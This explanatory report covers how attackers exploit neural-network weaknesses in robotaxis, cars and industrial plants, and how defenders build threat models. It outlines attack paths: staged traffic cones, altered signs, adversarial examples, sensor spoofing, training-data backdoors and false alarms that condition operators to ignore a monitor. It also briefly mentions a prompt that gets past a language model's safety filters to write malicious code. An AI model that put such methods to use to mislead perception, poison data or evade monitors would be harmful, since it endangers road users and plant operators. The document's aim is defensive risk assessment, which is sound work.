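# How attackers exploit known weaknesses of AI-driven vehicles and infrastructure, and how defenders model and rank the threat

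## What an attacker exploits in an AI-driven machine

A robotaxi that stops for traffic cones also stops for a cone that someone has put down to block it, so anyone with a cone can halt the vehicle without touching its software.

The robotaxi is a cyber-physical system, meaning a machine or plant in which software senses and controls physical processes. So are drones, power grids, waterworks and ordinary cars with automatic braking. Many of these systems now depend on neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples, whereas older software followed rules written by an engineer. Researchers, regulators and bystanders have publicly described many of the networks' weaknesses. An attacker who finds one of these descriptions can create the situation in which the machine fails. Safety engineers traditionally study accidents and security engineers study break-ins, so neither field fully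 covers an attacker who causes an accident on purpose without breaking in.

### Sensing, perception, planning and control

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) assumes an automated car whose software works in four stages. Sensing collects raw measurements from cameras, radar and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Perception turns the measurements into a list of objects, or into an image in which every pixel carries a label such as "road" or "pedestrian". Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control carries out that choice by steering and braking. Trained neural networks are used mainly in perception. They also forecast where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will move, a use included in the survey *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025). Planning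 relies on perception's output, so if the list omits a pedestrian whom no other sensor detects, the car plans its path as though the road were clear.

Different attacks target different stages of the driving system. Spoofing targets sensing by feeding a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real. Yan and Yin note that security researchers have used spoofing to put false obstacles into LiDAR data. The network may then interpret its data correctly and still be wrong about the street. A traffic cone affects planning. According to Cuthbertson, in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs*, the driving software treats a cone as an active construction hazard that the car cannot pass. *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones* (Stumpf, 2023) quotes Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, as saying that activists misunderstand how cones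 disable its cars. If Cuthbertson's explanation holds, the camera network has recognised the cone correctly, so a better camera network would not remove the weakness.

A waterworks or an electrical substation has the same chain with different parts. Sensors report tank levels, pressures or voltages. A programmable logic controller (PLC), the small industrial computer that operates pumps, valves and switches, compares the readings with limits and acts on fixed rules. Engineers call the computers and networks that run physical equipment operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from office IT. If a plant has a trained neural network at all, it is more often outside the control loop than inside it, and it checks the readings for signs of a fault or an intruder, or forecasts demand. An attacker who misleads a car's perception can therefore move the car, whereas one who misleads a plant's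 monitor can hide a problem or raise a false alarm but usually needs a further step to damage the plant.

### Insufficiency, trigger and threat model

The most useful terms for describing what an attacker exploits come from accident prevention. ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise in road vehicles without any fault or break-in. Its central term is "functional insufficiency", meaning a limitation of a system that works as designed. Some insufficiencies lie in the specification, such as one that omits an uncommon road sign. Others lie in performance, such as a sensor whose range is too short. A triggering condition is a real-world situation in which an insufficiency leads to unsafe behaviour.

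ISO gives the example of a car whose automatic emergency braking mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway, although no part has broken. The insufficiency is the system's inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever in the scene led to the mistake. Under the standard, one component's wrong output becomes hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle only if the other components fail to compensate, and harm follows only if somebody is in the way and nobody regains control in time. The same steps help in judging attacks. An attack that makes one network output wrong achieves the first step, whereas a system-level attack changes what the whole machine does.

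ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, and its definition of misuse leaves out use intended to cause harm. For attacks that exploit "vehicle security vulnerabilities", it refers readers to ISO/SAE 21434. Whether a cone rule counts as a security vulnerability depends on the definition. It does under the broad definition in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025), which covers exploitable weaknesses in a system's design, implementation, data handling or operating environment.

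The same paper describes AI security in terms of an asset of value, an adversary and a vulnerability. These are also the core of a threat model, which is a written account of what is to be protected, who might attack it, what they know and can reach, and how they might proceed. For the cone, the asset is the car's ability to keep moving, the adversary is anyone on the pavement, and the knowledge they need fits in one sentence.

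In ordinary hacking, the attacker finds an error in a program, uses it to gain access, and then gives the machine commands. Triggering an insufficiency in principle requires no such access, because the input arrives through the sensors, as the designers intended, and the software processes it exactly as written. Passwords and encryption offer no protection, and the logs may contain nothing except an odd scene. Fixing the weakness usually means retraining a network or redesigning a function, which takes longer than correcting a line of code. The two kinds of attack can overlap, though. In one scenario that Pavlitska and colleagues list, an attacker delays the data on its way from perception to planning, which would presumably require existing access to the vehicle's computers.

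### Five limitations of neural networks

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered so that a trained network misinterprets it. In the classic form, the change is too slight for a person to notice. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internal parameters and can calculate which alteration will shift its output most. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks those parameters. They may submit many inputs and observe the outputs, or develop an adversarial example on their own model and use it on the target, hoping it fools both. Yan and Yin remark that most automated driving systems are black boxes to outsiders, while much of the research on fooling trajectory prediction still assumes white-box access. Success rates from such research are therefore better evidence about the networks than about what an outsider could do to a car.

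Adversarial examples exploit only one of several weaknesses. Pavlitska and colleagues take five weaknesses from an earlier taxonomy of camera perception in highly automated driving and, for each, describe scenarios in which an attacker exploits it.

| Limitation | What it means | One way to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The network performs unreliably on things unlike its training data | Putting an object of a kind the network has never seen in front of the vehicle |
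| Efficiency | The network needs a great deal of computing power for timely answers | Changing the scene rapidly, for instance with flickering lights, to slow perception down |
| Explainability | Nobody can readily trace why the network gave an answer | Causing misclassifications that investigators cannot trace afterwards |
| Plausibility | The network can be confident of things that are physically impossible | Provoking detections such as a floating pedestrian, which mislead the planner |
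| Robustness | Small changes to the input can alter the answer | Fixing a sticker to a vehicle so that the network sees an empty road |

Poor explainability doesn't give an attacker access, but it helps one who already has access stay unnoticed, and it slows the people who have to work out what happened. Many image networks do the same amount of arithmetic on every frame, whatever the frame contains. With those networks, the delay in the efficiency scenario would have to come from later steps, where the work grows with the number of objects to sort and track. The paper singles out generalisation and robustness as the limitations that matter most, a judgement its authors made without incident data.

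They also distinguish weaknesses of nurture, such as biased or thin training data, from weaknesses of nature. More or better data can often fix the first kind. Sensitivity to small, well-chosen changes may be of the second kind, arising from how networks draw boundaries between categories, in which case more data can't remove it completely. An attacker can therefore probably exploit a structural weakness for longer than a gap in the training data, which the next update may close.

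Under robustness, the paper lists a second scenario, in which the attacker slips manipulated images into the training data so that the network behaves wrongly in particular contexts. The result is usually called a backdoor, which is behaviour hidden in a trained network that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The attacker creates both the insufficiency and the condition that triggers it, but must gain access to the training data long before the machine is on the road.

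All five descriptions concern cameras in cars, but they probably apply in part to a plant. A monitoring network that was not trained on readings from a certain pump failure has a similar generalisation problem.

### Why intent changes the arithmetic

ISO defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For accidents, much of that probability depends on how often the triggering condition occurs. Suppose a certain arrangement of light and road markings makes a car brake hard, and it occurs once in a million kilometres. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reports that Waymo's fleet covers about 4 million miles (6.4 million kilometres) a week, so the fleet would meet the condition about six times a week. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* puts the number of vehicles under recall at 4,488. Spread over that many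 vehicles, each car would meet the condition once in roughly thirteen years. If the braking seldom hurts anyone, a safety engineer could reasonably accept the risk.

An attacker can create the arrangement at will, perhaps ten times in one night on one street, so the million kilometres no longer enter the calculation. The risk then depends on the chance that the car reacts when the condition is present, the harm that follows, and the number of people able and willing to try. Severity also changes, because an attacker can wait for a crowded road, whereas accidental triggers occur on empty and crowded roads alike.

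Backup systems lose some of their value in the same way. If a camera and a LiDAR each miss an obstacle once in ten thousand encounters, and their misses are independent, both miss it once in a hundred million. That figure assumes the encounters happen by chance. An attacker who knows what defeats each sensor can try to create both conditions at once, which may be hard, but the figure doesn't measure how hard. Lin and colleagues illustrate the general point with a checksum, a short number computed from a message and sent with it so that the receiver can detect transmission errors. A checksum detects errors caused by random noise, but an attacker who alters the message can compute a matching checksum, so the receiver needs a code that depends on a secret key.

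Not every rare condition is dangerous. An attacker cannot create low winter sun or fog at a given junction, and may be seen on a public street. The analyst needs to assess attack feasibility instead of frequency. Feasibility is how easy the attack is, judged by the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment it needs. Mileage records do not measure feasibility. Waymo's statement that its cars cause far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers may well be correct, but the miles behind it mostly sample the conditions of everyday traffic.

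### AI as the target and AI as the tool

The attacks described so far target AI. People also use "AI attack" to mean an attack in which the attacker uses AI, for example a language model that helps to write malicious code or search a network for openings. The victim of such an attack may contain no AI, as with a pumping station whose PLC follows fixed rules. Existing terminology makes the two kinds of attack easy to confuse. Lin and colleagues point out that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* puts malicious use, including cyber offence, under "AI safety", along with a model's own accidental failures.

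The right defences depend on whether AI is the target or the attacker's tool. A machine whose neural network is the target needs better perception, cross-checks between sensors and a safe fallback for uncertain situations. If an intruder is using AI to work faster, a plant needs mostly the same defences as before, such as separated computer networks and prompt updates.

In some attacks, AI is both the target and the tool. In a black-box transfer attack, the attacker uses one network to prepare inputs that fool another. In an example from Lin and colleagues, an attacker writes a prompt that bypasses a language model's safety filters and makes the model produce malicious code.

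### How weaknesses become known

Published research is the oldest source of known weaknesses. Yan and Yin review a decade of it and show that the number of papers has grown so much that they wonder whether the valuable problems are running out. This literature is less useful to an attacker than its size suggests. Of the roughly fifty classic methods in their table, they mark two as physical attacks. The rest alter digital inputs that a person at the roadside cannot reach, though they compiled the table from digital methods, so it under-represents the work on stickers and signs. An attacker can reliably learn from a paper which kinds of scene give the AI trouble.

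Recall and incident reports are more specific because they concern products in service. On 20 November 2026 Waymo announced two recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One concerned cars that might enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. The other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. According to a second-hand summary of the filings on AutoSpies, a car-news site, the robotaxi stopped as instructed, lost sight of the officer behind cross-traffic, and rolled forward into another vehicle.

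Such a filing gives an attacker a plain-language description of a triggering condition. This one came too late to be of much use, because Waymo had completed the software update for hand signals on 6 November, two weeks before the announcement, and had taken its cars off US freeways while it worked on the other remedy. Disclosing a weakness before a remedy is in place would be riskier. Lin and colleagues describe a standing tension in which openness that serves safety can also reveal vulnerabilities.

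The recalls also show a second difficulty, which is deciding how cautiously a car should treat closures. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after several of the company's cars had entered active construction zones, so the public complaint was that the cars weren't cautious enough. But a prankster can stop a car that obeys every cone. Unless the car can tell a real closure from a staged one, engineers who tune it to avoid one of these errors risk more of the other.

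Videos reach the widest audience and require the least knowledge. Fortune (2023) reported that activists in San Francisco spread the cone method through a TikTok clip. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) discusses footage of a Waymo trying to drive past a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave across all lanes to slow the traffic behind them. *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California* (Wang, 2025) shows three cars stopped at once in a crowd. A clip seldom shows which sensor or rule was responsible, but an attacker who only wants the same result does not need to know.

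The last source is experiment. Anyone can buy a car with driver assistance, a drone or a PLC and test it in private for as long as they like, with no operator watching. Robotaxis belong to the companies that run them, so experiments on them have to happen on the street, in front of the cars' own cameras. The effort is worthwhile in both cases because the machines are alike. A weakness found in one car, unlike a human driver's bad habit, is likely to be present in every other car with the same software until the next update. Each of Waymo's two recalls, for example, appears to cover its entire driverless fleet.

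## How threat models for vehicles and infrastructure are built

Engineers try to find a machine's weaknesses before an attacker does, and they do much of this work on paper. For road vehicles, the usual method is threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), a sequence of steps in ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard from ISO and the engineering society SAE International. A TARA records what analysts think an attacker could do, so it can cover attacks that nobody has yet carried out, but it is weaker evidence of danger than an experiment.

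### From item to attack path

*Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) explains the steps with an example from the standard, a car's headlamp system. The analysts first define the item, which is the component or set of components that performs one function of the vehicle. This item switches the headlamps on and off, and dips them when a camera detects an approaching car. The analysts draw a boundary around the item and note what crosses it.

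They then list the assets: the components, data or communications that have value or contribute to value. For each asset they name the cybersecurity properties that need protection, typically confidentiality, integrity (nobody has altered the asset) and availability (it is there when needed). One asset in the headlamp system is the signal that requests light, and the property to protect is its integrity.

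A damage scenario describes the harm to a road user if the asset loses that property. In the example, the lamps go out while the car is travelling at night, and it hits a tree. A threat scenario is the cause of that damage, here a forged signal that switches the lamps off. An attack path is the set of deliberate actions that would carry out the threat scenario. The attacker in the example enters through the Bluetooth connection and takes over one onboard computer after another until one of them can send the forged signal. Analysts can work down from a threat scenario to its possible paths, or up from known weaknesses. After identifying the paths, they rate the impact of the damage and the feasibility of each path.

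Analysts who start from damage focus on attacks that would hurt somebody. But the standard doesn't prescribe a method for finding threats or paths, so the result depends on what the analysts are used to looking for. In the example's other damage scenario, the lamps stay on low beam because information about approaching cars doesn't get through, and the attacker again enters through Bluetooth. A roadside light that the camera mistook for an approaching car might have the same effect, but the example considers only the Bluetooth, cellular and diagnostic connections as entry points.

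### Sign recognition through the same steps

Suppose the item is camera-based sign recognition in an automated car. It takes in camera images and sends planning a list of signs with their positions. Pavlitska and colleagues define a broader item, a perception module that also detects objects and labels pixels.

A threat model depends heavily on where the analysts draw the boundary of the item, the system being analysed. In *Automating Vehicle SOA Threat Analysis Using a Model-Based Methodology*, Dantas, Barner and colleagues analysed Apollo, an open-source driving system, and placed its sensors outside the item as public interfaces that outsiders may reach. With that boundary, light entering the camera is outside input, just as a Bluetooth message is, and the analysts have to ask who can supply it, which in the case of a road sign is anyone who can walk up to it.

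Pavlitska and colleagues keep three assets in their analysis: the integrity of the sensor data, the behaviour of the network, and the outputs of perception. They exclude the runtime environment, the configuration and calibration data, and the pipeline for training and updating the model because, they argue, the limitations of neural networks do not directly affect these. Excluding the pipeline is hard to reconcile with their own scenario of manipulated training images, which enter through it. A TARA for sign recognition should probably include the pipeline.

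Under ISO/SAE 21434, analysts consider safety, financial, operational and privacy harm. A car that reads too high a speed limit might take a bend too fast. One that reads too low a limit might brake on a fast road and be hit from behind. A car might also cross a junction without stopping. If the function only switches off, the harm is operational, and perhaps financial if many owners complain. Several threat scenarios could lead to these outcomes.

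| Threat scenario | Asset and property | Attack path in outline |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a real sign so that the network reads a different one | Sensor data, integrity | Reach the sign and alter it; the network misreads it as the car passes; nothing else in the car corrects the reading |
| Someone puts up a realistic sign without authority | Sensor data, integrity | Place the sign; the network reads it correctly; the car has no way to check who put it there |
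| Someone hides a sign | Perception outputs, availability | Reach the sign and cover it; the car relies on the camera alone |
| Someone sends a false reading inside the car | Perception outputs, integrity | Gain access to a connected onboard computer; reach the internal network; replace the genuine message |
| Someone plants altered images in the training data | Network behaviour, integrity | Gain access to the data; wait for the maker to train and release the model; show the car the trigger |

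Only the false reading inside the car resembles the headlamp example. The roadside paths need no access to the car's electronics, and they end with events that are not the attacker's actions, such as a neural network misreading a sign. The standard defines an attack path as a set of deliberate actions, so a team that follows the definition literally could leave those events out. The SOTIF chain from insufficiency to hazardous behaviour includes them. The analysts then have to ask whether a stored map, another sensor or the driver would correct the error in time.

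*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of an automated golf cart, first in a fully virtual environment and then on rollers in a laboratory. In the laboratory, the cart's network often labelled a panel with a picture of a car on it as a bed. The cart also sometimes judged an object at a safe distance to be too close, and after a single brake instruction it could not accelerate again until it had stopped completely. The virtual tests had revealed neither the poor detection nor the forced stop, so a threat model based on them would have missed that one false reading can halt the cart. The team proposed braking only after several consecutive brake signals, which would make a stop harder to provoke but would presumably also delay braking for a real obstacle.

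### STRIDE and attack trees

Many teams use STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist named for the initials of six threat categories, to look for threat scenarios. Each category corresponds to a security property that the attacker violates.

| Category | Property violated | Example for sign recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A sign that poses as the road authority's |
| Tampering | Integrity | An alteration to a real sign, or to the stored network |
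| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A culprit who can deny the act because the car kept no usable record |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A leak of the network's parameters |
| Denial of service | Availability | A covered sign or a blinded camera |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An entertainment app that acquires the right to send sign readings |

The definitions that Marques and colleagues reproduce come from computer security, but some can also cover physical objects on the street. Tampering, for instance, means modifying something on disk, on a network, in memory "or elsewhere", which can include a signpost. A threat may belong to more than one category. The cone in front of a robotaxi is denial of service by its effect and arguably also spoofing, because it implies a closure that no authority has ordered.

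STRIDE covers six kinds of threat but doesn't describe how an attacker would carry them out. Marques and colleagues add the methods by linking each category to CAPEC, a catalogue of more than 500 attack patterns maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government.

An attack tree, a technique that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999, shows the ways an attacker could achieve a goal. The goal, for example "the car adopts a wrong speed limit", is at the root, and the ways to achieve it branch out below. At an OR node any one branch is enough, and at an AND node the attacker needs all of them. In this example the root would be an OR node, because the attacker could change a sign, forge a message inside the car or corrupt the training data. Changing a sign would be an AND node, because the attacker must reach a sign that the car will pass,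 make the network misread it, and ensure that the map doesn't contradict the false reading.

If every leaf has an estimate of effort, the effort at an AND node is the sum of its branches, and at an OR node it is the smallest of them. Suppose an attacker can either alter a sign, which takes two hours, or forge a message inside the car, which takes two hundred. The effort at the root is then two hours. If the engineers add a map check that takes forty hours to defeat, the total rises to forty-two. But where roadworks have made the map out of date, the attacker can avoid the check, and if finding such a place takes an hour, the total falls to three. The engineers could miss this route, because the tree includes only the attacks they thought of.

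### What UN Regulation 155 requires

Many countries, including Japan, the United Kingdom and the members of the European Union, legally require carmakers to do this analysis under vehicle regulations administered by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The United States does not take part in the UNECE approval scheme, so the rules do not bind Waymo's American fleet.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires two approvals. The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the processes it uses to find, assess, treat and monitor risks throughout a vehicle's life. The certificate lasts at most three years. Each vehicle type then needs its own approval, for which the manufacturer must identify the critical elements, carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment", apply proportionate protections and test them. The vehicle must help detect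 attacks and provide data that investigators can use to reconstruct them. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor vehicles on the road and report its findings, including any new attacks, to the authority at least once a year.

The approval authority examines the documents and tests a vehicle, concentrating on risks that the manufacturer's assessment rated high, although it may look at others. A manufacturer that underrates a threat therefore makes an official test of it less likely. The manufacturer remains responsible even when another company supplies the camera and its network. According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, advice from the Vehicle Certification Agency (the British approval authority), only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval, and they must identify the risks from their suppliers and pass security requirements on to them.

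An annex lists threats that every assessment must consider, but it has no entry for trained networks or altered signs. The nearest entries are spoofed messages (including false satellite-navigation signals), interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, and manipulation of the information a sensor collects (the example is a gearbox sensor). The listed protections fit a sign poorly, because a car can check the authenticity of a digital message but a road sign carries no signature, and access controls do not apply to a public pavement. Elsewhere, the annex suggests a more suitable protection, comparing data from different sources when someone may have manipulated a sensor.

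A manufacturer's assessment must also cover relevant risks that aren't on the list. But UNECE defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to "electrical or electronic components", and a manufacturer could argue that paint on a sign is not one. Approval under the regulation is therefore good evidence that the company looked for break-ins, but much weaker evidence that anyone examined the roadside attack paths.

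### The gap between the safety and security standards

The main automotive standards each cover risks with a different cause. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) assigns malfunctions of electrical and electronic components to ISO 26262, foreseeable misuse and technological shortcomings to what became ISO 21448, and deliberate interference to ISO/SAE 21434. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate accidental failures by severity, exposure and controllability in a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA).

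None of these standards fully covers an altered sign. ISO 26262 does not apply because nothing in the car has malfunctioned, and the attacker's intent puts the case outside ISO 21448. ISO/SAE 21434 does cover attackers, but it barely covers how trained networks fail. In a comparison of nine standards and laws, Pavlitska and colleagues judge that it addresses only one of the five network limitations they list. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) adds that the standard covers risk management and leaves specific attacks out of scope.

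*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) shows a practical effect of the exclusion in ISO 21448. The paper presents a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, for a trained network that detects pedestrians for emergency braking. It follows a draft of the standard and leaves out security altogether because of the exclusion. The omission is within the rules, but readers of the safety case cannot learn from it how the braking system responds to deliberate attempts to fool it.

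Reasonably foreseeable misuse is the closest ISO 21448 comes to covering malicious behaviour. It includes a driver who stops watching the road because the car steers itself, or who turns on a motorway function in a town. These drivers use the car in ways its designers did not intend, but they do not want a crash. An attacker may create the same physical situation as an accident does. A stop sign that a teenager sprays for fun is one of the ordinary conditions a SOTIF analysis should consider, whereas a sign sprayed to deceive cars is a matter for the TARA. Because the camera receives the same image in both cases, the teams doing the two analyses may each cover half the problem, or each assume that the other has covered it.

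*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes how the SOTIF process sorts situations into known safe, known unsafe, unknown unsafe and unknown safe. Engineers search for unsafe situations they do not know about, then modify the function until the known ones are safe or the remaining risk is acceptable. Some known unsafe situations stay in the product because they are rare, but an attacker with a list of them could stage them deliberately.

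The safety process can also serve security. The 2021 evaluation framework applies the SOTIF improvement cycle to compromised sensors and checks whether the system fails partly, fails completely or stays safe. Pavlitska and colleagues go further and combine a HARA with a TARA. Both analyses start from the same item definition and the same list of network limitations. The HARA then covers hazards and the TARA covers threats, which leads to a safety goal and a security goal that the team can compare. A team working this way would analyze the sprayed sign twice, once for each motive, using the same definition of the system.

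Two newer documents deal directly with trained networks. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Pavlitska and colleagues say it gives the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning and recommends redundancy, robustness tests and more varied training data. Under UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, developers write a safety case and must rigorously justify its claims. Pavlitska and colleagues report that the standard explicitly mentions vulnerability to adversarial inputs. Both documents make it harder to overlook a fragile network, but they are safety documents and don't include the TARA's sequence from asset to attack path. Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that none of the standards fully covers the limitations.

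### Zones, conduits and catalogues of attacks

A carmaker analyses one design and builds it many thousands of times, but a waterworks or substation is usually one of a kind, with equipment from several decades and suppliers. Its engineers therefore start by mapping how the equipment is connected. Under IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, they divide the map into zones (groups of equipment with the same security requirements) and conduits (groups of communication channels that connect zones).

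For a waterworks, the PLCs and pumps might form one zone, the control room another and the office network a third. Safety equipment, such as an independent shut-off, should have its own zone, so that an intruder who controls the process does not also control the safety equipment. The engineers assess each zone and conduit, then choose a target security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations, while level 4 protects against determined attackers with extensive resources, sophisticated methods and specialist knowledge of control systems.

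If the plant adds a neural network to detect abnormal readings, the engineers have to assign it to a zone and map the conduits that feed it. This shows whether an intruder could reach the PLCs through the new monitor, but not whether the monitor can be wrong. Someone who physically disturbs a sensor sends a false reading through a legitimate conduit without breaking any access rule.

Analysts use catalogues to work out what an intruder would do inside the mapped system. ATT&CK for ICS, another MITRE publication, describes how attackers behave on industrial control systems (ICS). Its columns are tactics, the attacker's aims at each stage, from initial access through network discovery to physical impact. Each tactic lists techniques, the ways attackers have pursued that aim. Two tactics have no counterpart in office IT: inhibiting the response function, for instance by suppressing alarms, and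 impairing process control, for instance by changing the limits on which a controller acts. For each tactic, an analyst asks which techniques the plant would detect or prevent.

MITRE's ATLAS has the same layout for attacks on AI systems. One of its tactics is gaining access to the model, with techniques that range from obtaining the full model to using a product that contains it or only changing the physical environment its data comes from. The last technique covers attacks that use roadside signs or disturb sensors. An analyst of a plant with a trained monitor needs ATT&CK for ICS to identify routes to the pumps and ATLAS to identify ways to mislead the monitor. Both catalogues draw heavily on incidents and published research, so they are more useful for checking that a team hasn't overlooked a known method than for predicting a new one.

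### STPA-Sec and unsafe control actions

William Young and Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed STPA-Sec, which adapts Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to security. Safety engineers use STPA to work out, before any accident, how hazards could arise in a system. Analysts using STPA-Sec start instead with the losses that matter, such as deaths or a town without water, and consider the attacker only late in the analysis. They draw the system as a set of controllers, including human operators, that issue commands and receive feedback. Then they ask how each command could be unsafe.

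STPA lists four ways a control action can be unsafe. A controller that should stop a pump when a tank is full may fail to give the command, give it when the town needs water, or give it too early or too late. The fourth way applies to commands that last for some time, such as keeping the pump running, which the controller may end too soon or continue too long. For each unsafe control action, analysts look for explanations, called loss scenarios. The tank may overflow because a level sensor has failed, because someone has falsified its reading, or because an operator has ignored a true alarm after weeks of false ones. STPA-Sec adds deliberate causes to the accidental ones. The analysts can then change the design so that the tank does not overflow whatever the cause, for instance by adding a mechanical overflow pipe.

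Dantas and colleagues used ordinary STPA as the first half of a TARA. They modelled Apollo as 61 logical components with six sensors, and found four hazards and 21 loss scenarios. In one scenario, planning sends a wrong trajectory to control and the car comes too close to another object. They turned the scenarios into assets and threats, and wrote software that applied rules about an intruder's abilities to the model. The software listed 246 attack paths, including some they had not found in earlier publications. They argue that the threat analysis is complete relative to the safety analysis because every loss scenario leads to a threat scenario.

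The figure of 246 is a count of routes through a diagram under certain assumptions about the intruder, and it doesn't show how many would work on a vehicle. Starting from safety can also leave out confidentiality. Dantas and colleagues say that a safety analysis cannot produce confidentiality requirements, because a loss of confidentiality does not cause safety-related damage. But leaking a trained network's parameters may cause such damage indirectly. Someone who obtains them can mount a white-box attack, which could make a vehicle misread a sign months after the theft.

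### Official guidance on AI in operational technology

On 3 December 2025, nine cybersecurity and law-enforcement agencies from seven countries published voluntary guidance on AI in industrial plants, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the Australian Cyber Security Centre and the seven other agencies. The agencies ask owners of critical infrastructure to understand AI, consider whether they need it, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and safe ways for the AI to fail.

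The agencies place uses of AI on the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing a plant into levels, from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3, where they are used to detect early signs of faults or forecast maintenance, and large language models run at the business levels. Some modern PLCs already run small trained models, for example to detect anomalies locally or keep equipment in a safe state. In those plants, an attacker who misleads the model may be closer to affecting physical equipment such as pumps than one who misleads a monitor on a separate computer.

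CISA and its partners tell operators to keep adding attack methods specific to AI, such as adversarial inputs and data poisoning, to their threat models. They recommend ATLAS as a supplement to MITRE's ATT&CK matrix for Enterprise, which describes attacks on office computers. They don't mention the matrix for industrial control systems (ICS) there, although a plant would seem to need it more. They also warn that an AI project tends to collect process data in one place, and anyone who stole it could use it to plan a more precise attack on the equipment.

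Much of the advice limits what a misled or compromised model can do. Data should move out of the plant to the AI system without giving that system permanent access to the plant. A person should approve active control, and the plant should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. Operators should check the AI's output against other evidence, including vibration, voltage and their own senses. Language models, the agencies write, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. These measures help against both accidents and attacks, which is useful because operators often can't tell them apart at first.

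The agencies also want operators to compare a model's false alarms with the number of real events. Suppose a monitor checks a plant once a minute and raises a false alarm in one check out of a thousand. It produces about 526 false alarms a year, or ten a week. If the plant has one real intrusion that year, operators will have learned to assume that alarms are false, and an attacker could trigger a few more false alarms beforehand to reinforce that assumption.

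The guidance gives less detail on how to carry out the analysis. Its worked example is a fictional system that predicts failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The example gives targets for cost and downtime and names only one risk, that the operator may replace equipment too early. It does not consider that the model might miss a coming failure, or that an attacker might want it to. The agencies acknowledge part of the difficulty, noting that current international technical standards for AI mostly address its deployment in IT.

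### Which attacker to assume

Every method so far needs an assumption about what the attacker knows and can reach. *Crash Course* (Marchiori, Brighente and Conti, 2024) argues that research on automated cars has assumed too much. It reviews 14 papers on attacks that mislead a trained model in use and identifies four things such attacks may require.

- Model parameters, as in a white-box attack.
- Model output, as in a black-box attack that relies on repeated trials.
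- Direct input, meaning control over the data that reaches the network. An attacker would need this to add faint noise to every camera image, and would first have to break into the vehicle's internal network.
- Physical placement of an altered object. The attacker must know where the target will drive, and the object has to work in the weather and light of the day.

Their realistic attacker has limited access to the model's architecture, knows little about its training data, cannot easily manipulate sensors in real time, and has to cope with changing road conditions. They therefore conclude that manufacturers should keep their models secret until better defences exist. They admit that this is security by obscurity, which security engineers generally distrust because secrecy is hard to restore once lost.

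The paper is useful because it separates requirements that a headline success rate doesn't show. But it is a work in progress without experiments, and its ratings of how humans and machines cope with attacks are judgements. The main objection to it is that attackers have ways around a closed model.

One way to attack a model without its parameters is to develop an alteration on the attacker's own model and transfer it. Marchiori and colleagues accept that attacks can transfer, but cite earlier research in which simple changes to the image, made without using any model's parameters, often did better than transferred attacks. They present this as reassuring, but it could equally be a reason for concern, because an attacker who does better with simple changes has less need of the parameters the manufacturer is protecting.

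Attackers can also buy the product. Marchiori and colleagues say that an attacker would have to own the target vehicle's recognition model to query it, which they describe as additional effort. For a car on sale, that effort includes buying the car, or its camera unit from a scrapyard. The buyer would normally see only what the car displays or does, not the network's internal confidence, so each trial gives less information than in the laboratory, but the buyer can make up for that by running many trials. Some driving systems are also not secret. Dantas and colleagues note that developers have used Apollo, whose code is public, for autonomous taxis and buses.

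The researchers also disagree about how easily attackers could poison training data. Marchiori and colleagues leave poisoning out of their review because they expect carmakers to produce their own datasets and check them by hand. Pavlitska and colleagues treat injecting manipulated images as easy. Neither paper examines how an actual manufacturer collects its data, so a TARA team has to ask its own company and suppliers.

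A threat model can avoid choosing one "realistic" attacker by listing several. Applied to sign recognition, the four requirements look different for each.

| Attacker | Parameters | Output | Direct input | Physical placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passer-by | No | Only what passing cars visibly do | No | Yes |
| Owner of the same model of car | Only by extracting them from the hardware | What the car displays and does, in repeated trials | On their own car | Yes |
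| Intruder on the car's internal network | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
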